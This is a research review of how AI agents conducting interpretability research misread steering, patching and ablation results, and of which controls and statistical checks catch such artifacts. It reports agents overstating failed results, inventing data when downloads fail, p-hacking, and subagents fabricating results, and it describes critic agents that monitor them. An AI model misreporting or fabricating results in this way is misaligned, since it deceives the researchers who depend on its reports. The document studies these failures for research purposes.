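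In one replication, an agent proposed a circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. It then tested how much of the model's normal logit difference the circuit could produce by itself. The result was −4.2%, so the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent nevertheless reported that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was remembering published work. This is a serious reporting error, but the agent did not mistake an artifact for a mechanism, because the experiment had produced no effect that supported the hypothesis. The negative result may itself have been an artifact, since running a circuit alone means ablating everything else, which can break a circuit that works in the intact model.

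The other case fits the definition better. An agent studying how a model handles unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit, even though ablating it had only 0.73 times as much impact as a random ablation. The agent's own control therefore showed that the effect wasn't specific to the circuit. This is one case among 20 agent-written outputs, and nobody counted how many of the others would have failed the same comparison.

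The outputs date from early 2026 or before, and newer models have since succeeded those that produced them.

### Does running the code help a reviewer?

Bai and colleagues also tested two weaker versions of their evaluator. One could read the code but not run it, and the other saw only the written report. The table shows how often each version agreed with human experts who used the same checklist.

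| Evaluator | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Reads the code without running it | Not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Reads only the report | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

Running the code made a large difference to judgements about whether results can be reproduced or extended. But the items about overclaiming fall under coherence, where an evaluator that saw only the report agreed with the experts almost as often as the full system did. The report-only evaluator was also harsher, failing 50% of outputs for missing justification, compared with 23.3% for the full system. The test of a version that reads code without running it excluded these items, so it doesn't show that execution helps much in catching unsupported conclusions, although execution can expose the details behind such a conclusion.

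Rerunning an agent's code can rule out fabricated or unstable results, but it is a weak test for artifacts. If the agent used too large a steering coefficient, the rerun would use the same coefficient and produce the same misleading effect.

The evaluator also missed 20 of the 87 failures that human experts found, though it found 51 that they had missed. One of the 20 it missed involved a claim about a neuron in a study of multilingual instructions. The agent reported a support value of +0.13 for the whole task, although the value came only from translation. A count of misreported mechanisms would have to include errors like this, in which an agent infers a general role from a narrow result.

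### Features chosen without seeing their effects

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, measures how well agents find features that match a concept, not how they interpret steering. It gave ten AI agents a series of concepts, such as Portuguese text or earnings reports, and had them search 131,072 SAE features in a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the best match to each. The agents could write their own texts and see how strongly each feature responded. The researchers steered the model with a feature only after an agent had submitted it as its choice, and the agents never saw the results.

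The benchmark shows how reliably a feature's activations indicate its effects. A language model rated how strongly each output expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is the increase in this rating over the unsteered model or a random direction of equal length, whichever was rated higher, as a percentage of the 4 points. The reference features, called Expert, came from a public database or the researchers' own selection procedure.

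| | Best agent average | Expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the concept apart from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The agents' features nearly matched the Expert features at picking out the right texts but had only about half the effect on the output. In one round of the Portuguese task, at least five of the ten agents submitted a feature with a steering score of 0. If any of those agents had reported that "this feature makes the model write Portuguese", the claim would have been wrong, but the mistake would have been an untested prediction, not a misread intervention.

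Tan and colleagues say that agents frequently misinterpret measurements, but they give individual cases rather than a count. In that Portuguese round, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that responded more strongly to an English translation (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for descriptions of clinical symptoms, chose a feature that responded at 70.25 to a patient history containing no symptoms, and dismissed that response as negligible. When the researchers steered with this feature and asked Gemma to introduce itself, it claimed to be a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

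The same agents can also interpret such evidence well. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded to real cats at 32.92, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". It responded at 44.00 and 24.54, so the agent concluded that the feature tracked the letters "cat" and rejected it. The coffee feature that also responded to "coffin" had the same problem.

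A good steering score supports at most an effect claim and some degree of specificity, though Tan and colleagues treat steering as the test that separates superficial correlates from real mechanisms. The random direction is also a weak control here. Pushing a model in a random direction will hardly ever make it write about tax returns, and on the 13 tasks where the paper reports this comparison, the random direction never produced the target concept. A random-direction control is a much harder test when the outcome is something like refusal or blackmail, which many kinds of disturbance can change.

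An agent that chooses its own steering strength can pick one that breaks many outputs, even if it checks a few prompts first. Before scoring a feature, the researchers tried several coefficients on five prompts and looked for one that left all five outputs coherent. On those 13 tasks, between 21% and 32% of the outputs from features other than the Expert ones were still broken, depending on the agent. If a coefficient breaks a quarter of outputs, there is a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that five independent outputs all stay coherent, and trying several coefficients makes it more likely that a bad one passes.

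Several of the ten models already have successors. Among the models with scores on a general index of AI ability, those with higher scores tended to do better on this benchmark overall (rank correlation 0.80). But a newer version won't necessarily do better. On steering, Claude Opus 5 averaged 29.0 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, averaged 26.6, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 7.1 between the predecessor's runs.

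### Do people make fewer of these mistakes?

No one seems to have measured the rate for human researchers either, but they make the same kinds of error. For example, they came up with the doubtful "previous-token head" label in Pythia-160M.

Bai and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of general research quality. On average, the human repositories passed 78.9% of checklist items, the agents' replications passed 75.0%, and their open-ended projects passed 75.7%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human repositories accompany published projects, while the agents had no reviewers or later revisions to catch their errors. The checklist for the human work also omitted the items about following instructions. The gap was much larger for reporting uncertainty, where 60% of the human repositories passed and none of the agents' outputs did. Without an estimate of uncertainty, an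 agent cannot tell whether its intervention really had a larger effect than the control.

SAEScientist-Bench overstates the human advantage when it compares agents' features with ones that experts selected, because the researchers checked the Expert features using the evaluation texts, which the agents never saw. Choosing a different feature from the expert's is also not always an error. For property listings, two features that agents chose raised the steering score to 90 and 94, compared with 39 for the Expert feature, although they also broke 33% and 53% of the outputs. Claude Opus 5 tested the Expert feature and then chose a different one in 27 of its 60 investigations, and only a case-by-case review could show how many of those choices were mistakes.

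## Why do agents accept misleading results?

An agent might accept a misleading result because it already expected that answer, because it prefers positive findings, because its tools report an effect with nothing to compare it to, or because its procedure ends once a hypothesis has some support. Only the role of expectation has been tested directly, and that test was in biology. Observations of whether agents prefer positive findings are mixed. The explanations involving tools and stopping rules fit how the agents work, but they are conjecture, because nobody seems to have changed the tools or the stopping rules and counted the resulting errors.

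### Circuits the model already knew

Haklay and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from interpretability. They tested whether their agent could rediscover what human researchers had published in six circuit studies. The circuits had 8 to 64 components each and came from models ranging from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. Two of the tasks were versions of the name task (IOI). The others were choosing a later year, completing an acronym, recalling an object's colour and remembering which box holds which object. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, analysed each circuit three times and made 6,382 tool calls in total. GPT-5 judged the results by matching each of the agent's descriptions to a published one.

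For comparison, the researchers built a one-shot system that used the same model but designed no experiments. They ran all the tools themselves on ten prompts, chose ten counterfactual prompts at random for the patching, and gave Claude all the results at once. This system agreed with the published descriptions about as well as the agent did.

A second measure, which doesn't rely on human descriptions, gave similar results. Haklay and colleagues reasoned that two attention heads with the same function should be interchangeable, so they swapped the weights of pairs of heads to score how well each system had grouped them. The agent's average score was higher than the one-shot system's on two of five tasks and lower on three. Being able to design experiments made little difference to the agent's final answers.

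One possible reason is that Claude knew some of the answers. When the researchers asked it to describe the IOI circuit without running anything, the excerpt they print from its reply put 16 of the 18 heads on their list into the right groups and had two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit, though less accurately. The agent's work didn't show this, because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task and most of the descriptions avoided the published terms. On the box task, Claude said it did not know the published circuit, but it could guess a similar algorithm from a single example.

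An agent that remembers the answer can get a good score from a poor experiment, and it has little reason to question an artifact that agrees with what it remembers. But memory can also help the agent catch an artifact that contradicts the remembered answer. For example, an agent that knew the name movers were important would be right to distrust an ablation of them that lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

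### Mixing in false results

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the IOI task before either system saw them:

reported result = (1 − α) × true result + α × permuted result

A permuted result contains the same numbers in a random order. Claude receives the true result at α = 0 and only the permuted one at α = 1. Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7, then fell substantially in both systems.

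Haklay and colleagues offer two readings of the flat stretch. Claude may have been relying on memory, or it may have recovered the pattern from the corrupted numbers. Some invented figures show that recovery is quite possible. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the recipient's name and 0.02 to each of ten other tokens. With α = 0.7, a single prompt will usually mislead, because the shuffled peak lands on some other token and gives it 0.57, while the recipient gets only 0.25. But the false peak lands somewhere different each time, so averaging over many prompts brings the recipient back:

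| Noise share α | Average attention to the recipient | Average attention to each other token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A careful reader of ten prompts could still find the pattern at α = 0.7 but would struggle at α = 0.9, which is roughly where accuracy fell. Memory may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of reading the data. It does rule out that the agent only recited from memory, because an agent that ignored its data would have done equally well at α = 1.

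The experiment is less informative about artifacts, because shuffled numbers point in a different direction on every prompt and average out. An unsuitable baseline or an oversized steering vector can push the output the same way on every prompt, in which case averaging makes the agent more confident without removing the error.

### When the evidence contradicts what the agent knows

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, separated the effects of memory and evidence more cleanly. Their agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, the researchers altered copies of the data so that the evidence for the right answer was missing or pointed to a different option. The Claude models they tested, including Opus 5.5, answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data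 and 83% with no data. When the evidence pointed to a different option, the models followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

The decisive comparison used ten questions about genes. Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in the data as well as in the questions:

| | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |

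Accuracy on the original data barely changed. The agents could therefore read the reversed evidence, but their knowledge of the named genes seems to have stopped them from acting on it. Zhang and Li call prior knowledge an important explanation but not necessarily the only one, since the codes also remove other clues. Trusting established biology over one strange dataset can be reasonable, but in most of the runs where agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

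Noticing a problem didn't always help either. When the evidence was missing, the agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. One agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset, then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". The multiple-choice format encouraged such answers, and adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit they earned.

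The percentages may not apply to interpretability agents, because they write their own conclusions. Memory may also explain why an agent reported a failed IOI replication as a success, as Bai and colleagues suspected, but they didn't run a version of the task with the familiar details disguised. Neither did Haklay and colleagues, who corrupted the results but left the task recognisable.

Their agent did sometimes disagree with the literature, with good reason. Its experiments first raised doubts about the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M, and the researchers' larger check, which gave the 42% figure, confirmed those doubts. On the box task, earlier work had labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend mainly to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Both systems described several of these heads differently. In a check on 500 examples, 28 of the 40 heads gave the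 correct object their highest attention less than half the time, and one did so in only 2% of cases.

These cases show that an agent can report what it measured even when it contradicts a published label. They are weaker evidence that an agent can resist its own expectations, because nobody established that Claude remembered those labels.

### Do agents prefer good news?

Goodfire, which has used agents for interpretability research, describes them as "biased toward optimism" and gives three examples. An agent that cannot download a dataset may invent the data and plot the trend it expected, which Goodfire calls shortcutting. An agent may also p-hack, for instance by describing an F1 score of 0.5 (where 1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal" or by featuring the one input in 100 that worked. Finally, it may mistake a bug for a breakthrough, accepting an accuracy of 100% when the code is plainly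 broken.

Taking a bug for a breakthrough comes closest to accepting an artifact, since the agent has a real output and misreads its cause.

Goodfire responds with critic agents, which are AI systems that look for faults in another agent's work. One kind reviews finished experiments. Another follows the session live and intervenes when it catches a shortcut. A third answers a researcher's questions about a session in progress, and can run on a different model from the agent it is checking. In one such session, GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. This evidence comes from one company's experience with models from 2025. Goodfire doesn't report how often the errors occur or how many the critics catch, and it expects many of these habits to disappear as models improve.

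*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that started with ambitious claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. In its "shadow evaluations", Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, and that paper's authors then reviewed the result. The study used two such papers, and their authors rejected both attempts. But a search of the logs and code found no significant case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting results to make its claim look stronger. In five instances a subagent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it.

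Both agents judged evidence badly. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours because it saw some positive results from the first, and it ignored the other two. The other agent had to design a detector for data that differ from what a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers had already raised many of the human reviewers' objections, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When the reviewing tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

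*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, that defended a negative result. The agent claimed to have refuted a hypothesis because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on synthetic data the agent had generated. It then raised the right objection, that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed it with three arguments that did not address it. An earlier version of the experiment, with a stronger signal in the data, had reached 100% accuracy.

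Agents may defend whatever conclusion they have reached, positive or negative. This is a conjecture from a handful of cases. If it holds, an agent that ablated a head and saw no effect because of self-repair could defend "this head does nothing" as stubbornly as another agent defends a mechanism that isn't there.

Testing only for optimism would therefore miss part of the problem. During the detector project, a replication briefly seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, and the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues don't report whether it would have checked a replication that agreed with it as carefully.

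### An effect with nothing to compare it to

The patching tool that Haklay and colleagues gave their agent takes a list of components and returns how much each patch changed the probabilities of the next word. It doesn't return the effect of the same patch on a random component for comparison. The agent is instructed to conclude that a component is "NECESSARY" for the best performance if patching it makes the right word less likely, and that it was "INTERFERING" if patching it makes that word more likely.

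Either conclusion could be wrong. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched activations from prompts with unrelated names into the name mover head L9H6, the logit difference rose. If the probability of the correct name also rose, an agent following these instructions would classify the head as interfering.

The instructions never call for the same intervention on an unrelated component, which would give the agent some idea of how large an effect to expect from a disturbance alone. The agent's tool would allow this, since it accepts any head or MLP. The instructions do require patching, because observation alone can't establish a component's role, and they call for experiments that could falsify a hypothesis. They recommend several counterfactual prompts and new examples beyond the original dataset. They also mention that the patched activation may be irrelevant and simply disable the head.

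In one printed run, the agent studied L9H9, the strongest name mover. After its first observations, it wrote five hypotheses. They all assumed that the head picks out a name and promotes it, but differed on how it does this. The agent then patched the head. In its final report, it cited a drop of 0.08 to 0.16 in the right answer's probability as evidence that the head contributes to correct predictions, but gave no figure for any other head. It also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which no experiment had addressed.

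The conclusion that the head helps was correct. But a fall of 0.08 to 0.16 could also come from a component that disturbs the name movers only when an agent patches it, and the report has no evidence to distinguish these cases. Raters found similar gaps in many of HyVE's experimental plans.

To find out whether a control would change the agent's conclusion, researchers would have to run the same agent with and without one on effects whose causes they knew. A control may not be enough by itself, since one of the agents that Bai and colleagues examined claimed to have found an important circuit even though a random ablation had done more damage than ablating the circuit. The biology agents that noticed missing evidence and answered anyway behaved similarly.

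### Stopping when something passes

Haklay and colleagues tell their agent to stop when it judges its hypothesis "proved", and HyVE moves on once a hypothesis has support. Both rules save computation, but they make weak tests riskier.

Suppose a wrong hypothesis has a 20% chance of passing its test, because many disturbances would produce the predicted effect. An agent that tries up to five wrong hypotheses, stopping at the first success, will accept one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵, if the tests are independent). If a control cuts the chance of passing to 2%, the figure drops to 10%. Requiring every hypothesis to pass a second test, also with a 20% pass rate for wrong hypotheses, would instead lower the figure to 18%, but only if wrong hypotheses don't pass both tests for the same reason. Running the same flawed patch on more prompts may add almost nothing.

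The arithmetic shows how early stopping could cause errors but doesn't establish that it does. The one-shot system couldn't stop early because it received all its results at once, yet it did about as well as the agent. This is slight evidence against early stopping as the explanation. But the one-shot system also couldn't follow up on suspicious results, and that disadvantage may have offset a benefit from seeing everything.

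Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues offer broader evidence in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, none of them interpretability. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the reasoning steps in a sample of the transcripts, after checking its labels against those of human experts. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the transcripts and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They revised a belief because evidence refuted it in 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%. Many of these agents had gone wrong before a stopping rule could matter. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which now have stronger successors.

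In the same study's statistical model of which runs succeeded, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, while the scaffold, the program that prompts the model and runs its tools, accounted for 1.5%. But Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two scaffolds, which differed in how the language model wrote down its actions. Neither required a control or a second test before the agent could accept a hypothesis, so the 1.5% doesn't measure how much such a requirement would help.

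A stricter procedure can at least change what agents write down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent state how strongly it believes each hypothesis and tie every change in belief to specific evidence. Without the protocol, an agent went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, and then to further hypotheses or tests, without recording its beliefs. With it, the agent started out believing the hypotheses it later supported about as strongly as those it later refuted, and changed its beliefs in response to the evidence. This record helps reviewers, but its reliability depends on the agent interpreting each result correctly. If the agent mistakes an artifact for supporting evidence, it will raise its belief and cite the artifact as the reason.

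## Which checks catch which artifact?

A useful check gives different results for an artifact and a real mechanism. No check does this for every artifact, so an agent has to choose its checks based on what could have gone wrong. In the table, one run means the model processes one prompt, or writes one answer, once.

| Possible artifact | Check | Result that counts against the claim | Extra runs per prompt |
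|---|---|---|---|
| Any vector of that size changes the output | Matched random directions | Random directions do about as well | One per direction |
| The vector drowns out the prompt | Dose-response curve within the natural range | The effect appears only at abnormal doses | One per coefficient |
| Steering damages the model in general | Reversed sign, coherence measure, unrelated tasks | Both signs act alike, the text degrades or other scores fall | One for the sign, separate runs for the tasks |
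| The vector promotes an answer's label | Swapped labels | The effect vanishes or follows the label | One |
| The result depends on the activation put in | Several baselines, both directions of patching | The component's rank or sign changes | One per baseline and direction |
| A patched direction activates an idle pathway | Patching the whole component | The direction has a large effect and the component almost none | One |
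| One score exaggerates or hides the effect | A second metric | The metrics disagree | None |
| Chance, or a quirk of a few prompts | Correction for multiple tests, new prompts | The effect is not significant or does not recur | None for the correction, a full repeat for new prompts |
| Any ablation of that size hurts | Random components of similar size | They cause similar losses | One per component or set |
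| Normalisation amplifies what is left | Frozen normalisation scale | The effect shrinks or reverses | One |
| Backups make a component look useless | Joint ablation | The joint loss far exceeds the separate losses | One per combination |
| The analysis finds mechanisms everywhere | Randomised model | The same finding appears in a model that has learned nothing | The whole analysis again |

### Random directions and the p-value

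For a matched random control, the agent repeats its experiment with N random directions of the same length as its own vector. If k of them have at least as strong an effect as the agent's vector, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

The added 1 counts the agent's own vector. If that vector were no different from the controls, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 vectors. With 99 controls, the lowest possible p is 0.01, and an agent needs at least 19 controls to reach 0.05. With a single control, p cannot fall below 0.5, however many prompts the agent uses. Testing 99 control directions on 20 prompts takes 1,980 runs.

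Steering needs to be compared with a random direction as well as with no steering, because random directions have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of a category labelled SOCIAL in OLMo's outputs by 6.6 percentage points. At the same strength, steering towards the category raised the rate by 17.1 points over no steering, and steering away lowered it by 24.4. Measured against the random direction, the effects are +23.7 and −17.8 points, so steering towards the category has the larger effect instead of the smaller. The paper calls one random direction a limited control because it can't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

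A vector can also outperform random directions without affecting the decision itself. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), strong steering flipped a model's decision in 78–99% of the conditions tested, compared with 10–30% for a random direction of equal length. But steering this strong can make the model favor one answer token, whatever that answer stands for. If an experimenter swaps the labels in half of the prompts and averages over all of them, the opposite effects on the measured decision cancel, which hides the vector's strong effect on the token.

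The remedy is to swap the answer labels and report results for each arrangement separately. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random directions of equal length. The steering vectors' average advantage was 4.94 standardised units with the original labels and 0.00 with the labels swapped. Each random direction gave nearly the same pair of figures, so adding more of them would not have exposed the problem.

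### Too many tests

An agent that searches a whole model runs many tests. If none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matters and the agent tests each at the 5% level, about seven will pass by chance (144 × 0.05 = 7.2), and the probability that none passes is 0.06%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144 = 0.00035. By the formula above, a head would need at least 2,879 controls to reach that. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. These corrections require no model runs, and they can change conclusions. At one low steering strength in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95% intervals for both steering directions excluded zero, but the Holm-adjusted p-values were both 0.0549, just above 0.05.

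Informal thresholds have the same problem. If the effects of 144 irrelevant heads followed a bell curve, the two-standard-deviation rule that Zhang and Nanda used would still pick out six or seven of them. In their tests on the name task (IOI), every head it picked belonged to the published circuit, but an agent studying an unfamiliar task has no published circuit to compare with.

A safeguard that takes less work is to select heads on one set of prompts and test only those heads on another. If about seven heads were selected by chance, an average of 0.36 would pass a second test at the 5% level. An artifact, however, will usually recur on new prompts of the same kind, so it helps to take the new prompts from a different source. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used questions from a new source to repeat its test of steering against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes,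 in three models. The effect held up in one model on a continuous score, and in none on accuracy.

### Dose, sign and side effects

Doses in a dose-response curve must be set relative to the typical activation norm at the chosen layer, so the agent has to record that norm first. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tries coefficients of ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 and ±2, which takes eight runs per prompt. A claim fails if the output changes only at doses well outside normal variation, or if it changes erratically instead of rising steadily with dose. The curve cannot detect a vector that directly promotes certain words, because that effect also grows smoothly.

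The curve should include a coefficient of zero. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, runs with a coefficient of zero matched the unmodified model in all 432 comparisons. A mismatch would have pointed to a bug or an accidental difference in settings.

Reversing a steering vector's sign takes one more run, and a targeted effect should reverse with it. Luo and colleagues audited an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B that raised the score by 4.23. Its exact negative lowered the score by 3.90, so general damage to the model is a poor explanation.

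Sign reversal doesn't show that the vector is labeled correctly. A vector for "contradict the user" would also reverse, and it would look like a truth vector if the user was wrong in every test prompt. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote mirrored prompts in which the user was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering improved answers to mistaken users in all four combinations but worsened answers to correct users in three.

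Measuring coherence requires a judge but no further runs of the steered model. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B rate steered texts for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and compared its ratings with those from people and a grammar checker. They measured the strength of an intervention by the normalised distance between the original and edited activations, so that they could compare methods whose coefficients mean different things. The interventions often damaged coherence and did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. A claim fails if its effect disappears when the agent counts only coherent outputs, but this check misses fluent text that avoids the question.

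An automatic judge also needs to be checked against human ratings. Luo and colleagues required an F1 score of 0.80 before they would rely on one, but the judge they tested reached 0.56, even though the human raters almost always agreed with one another.

Checking performance on unrelated tasks takes two runs per question, one with steering and one without. The agent should decide beforehand how large a drop in performance it will tolerate. Raj limited the damage on three general tests when choosing coefficients, but some of the chosen settings still harmed abilities those tests did not cover.

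### Counting both ways

An agent correcting a model's errors may count only the errors that disappear. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, also counted the correct answers that an intervention made wrong. They gave 400 patient messages to Qwen 2.5 7B. Doctors had judged that 144 of the messages contained a hazard, and the model detected 65 of these and missed 79.

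The researchers then averaged the model's activations on detected hazards, subtracted the average on missed ones, and added the resulting direction to the residual stream. They call this activation patching at layer 22 and TSV steering at layer 23, but both are steering as this report uses the term. They also raised 20 SAE features associated with hazards.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Correct detections lost (of 65) | Net gain |
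|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, strength 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Layer 22, strength 5 | 16 | 5 | +11 |
| Layer 23, strength 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| Layer 23, strength 10 | 19 | 4 | +15 |
| Hazard-related SAE features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random SAE features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At strength 1, the direction fixed six errors but also made six correct answers wrong, and a random direction did the same. An agent that counted only corrections would report just the six fixes.

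Basu and colleagues describe the baseline answers as random samples, while the steered model always wrote its most likely next word. If the counts of changed answers compare the two, some answers would have changed even without steering. Repeating the steered run with a vector of zeros would show how many.

The result at strength 10 looks more substantial. If corrections and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about 0.3% of the time. But the researchers ran out of computing time before completing the random control at that strength. They also tested the direction on the same 144 cases they had used to calculate it. The counts leave out the 256 harmless messages. A vector that made the model recommend an ambulance to everyone would correct every missed hazard and lose no detection, so the agent also has to count false alarms.

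Two zeros, as with the SAE features, are hard to interpret. The researchers had found 3,695 features significantly associated with hazards after correcting for multiple tests, yet raising the top 20 changed nothing. They suggest that later layers compensated. A bug is also possible, because their method replaces the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change at least a few answers. An agent should increase the steering strength until something changes before it concludes that the features have no role.

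The researchers ran a similar test on Steerling-8B, a model with built-in medical concepts. Suppressing the hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses and broke 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and broke 29.

The scoring method also affected the results. The original keyword search did not count advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider" as a detection. With a better search, the number of hazards counted as missed by Qwen without any intervention fell from 79 to 39.

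### Are random directions too easy to beat?

Critics can fairly say that beating random directions proves little, since those directions are almost perpendicular to anything the model uses. The AI Security Institute's shelf vector was a harder control because it came from a meaningful contrast.

Luo and colleagues put numbers on the objection. They first replaced the usual matching by length, since two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. Instead, they adjusted each coefficient until the vector changed the next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. They measured that amount by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Then they compared the anti-sycophancy vector, whose effect was 4.23, with three families of 320 controls:

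| Controls | 95th percentile of their effects | At least as strong as the vector | p after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Vectors built from the same examples with randomly flipped signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

The third p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 320) = 0.016, which is above the limit of 0.01 that the researchers had set. The vector's effect was therefore significant when compared with random directions, but not when compared with controls built the same way as the vector. The random directions also had an average effect of 1.12, over a quarter of the vector's.

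A sign-flipped control takes the differences between paired examples that make up the sycophancy steering vector, multiplies each by +1 or −1 at random, and averages them again. This keeps everything about the construction except the consistent link with sycophancy. But the control can end up identical to the steering vector. If 100 differences all point along the same direction u, random flips might leave 55 pointing along u and 45 pointing against it. The sum is then 10u, which becomes u again after rescaling.

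In the experiment, a quarter of the sign-flipped controls had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original vector, and the four that matched its effect had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The failed test therefore doesn't show whether a truly different direction would have the same effect. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines, which can be computed without running the model, next to the p-value.

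However, a direction doesn't have to be nearly identical to the vector to work. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect on average, which supports the earlier point that beating random directions doesn't show that the vector is the only direction that works.

A strict control is informative only if a real effect can pass it. Luo and colleagues tested a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed all of their tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. An agent that adopts stronger controls should also run them on a known effect like this one, so that when a claim fails, it can tell whether the claim is false or the test is impossible to pass.

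### Checks for patching

Patching one component takes three runs per prompt pair, one on each prompt and one with the patch in place. The agent can reuse the first two, so patching all 144 heads takes 146 runs in one direction and 290 in both. Each additional counterfactual prompt adds 145 runs in one direction or 289 in both.

A change in a component's rank or sign counts only against claims that don't state the patching conditions. For example, noising and denoising give conflicting results for L9H6, which rules out the claim "L9H6 supports the task" but not the narrower claim "Restoring L9H6 helps when the rest of the model is processing unrelated names." Patching with several baselines will still miss a component that does the same thing on every prompt the agent uses.

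An agent can calculate a second metric from logits it already has, without running the model again. Zhang and Nanda measured how much different parts of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. With Gaussian noise as the corruption, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens when they used probability, but 0.77 times when they used logit difference. The two metrics rank the positions in opposite order, and an agent that calculated only one would miss the disagreement.

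An agent that patches a single direction should also patch the whole component. A mismatch between the two results is a warning sign but not proof of an artifact, as with the MLP layer in GPT-2 small.

### Checks for ablation

For a random control, the agent ablates other randomly chosen components of the same type, ideally in nearby layers and with outputs of similar length, using the same baseline value. If its claim is about ten heads, each random set should also contain ten. The claim fails if a typical random set does comparable damage, as in the case from Bai and colleagues where a random ablation did more damage.

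Other heads are an imperfect control because some of them take part in the task. Suppose one of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit ranks 13th among all 144. Then 12 of the other 143 heads are at least as strong, and p = 13/144 = 0.09, so a head that belongs to the circuit fails. A component that every task needs can also pass, as the massive activations did, so the agent still has to test it on unrelated tasks.

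The agent can freeze the normalisation scale by recording the number that the final normalisation divides the residual stream by in the normal run, and reusing it in the ablated run. In the earlier example, this turned an apparent rise in the answer's score into a fall. For a component in the last layer, the agent can calculate the frozen-scale result from saved activations without another run. Freezing the final scale doesn't correct for later components that compensate, or for the normalisation steps before those components. It would also hide the effect of a head whose function is to lengthen the residual stream and so make the model less confident.

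Joint ablation tests whether backup components have hidden a component's importance. For two components, the agent compares the loss from removing both with the sum of the losses from removing each alone. This check matters most before an agent reports that a component does nothing, as with the backup head that HyVE found in Llama-3-8B.

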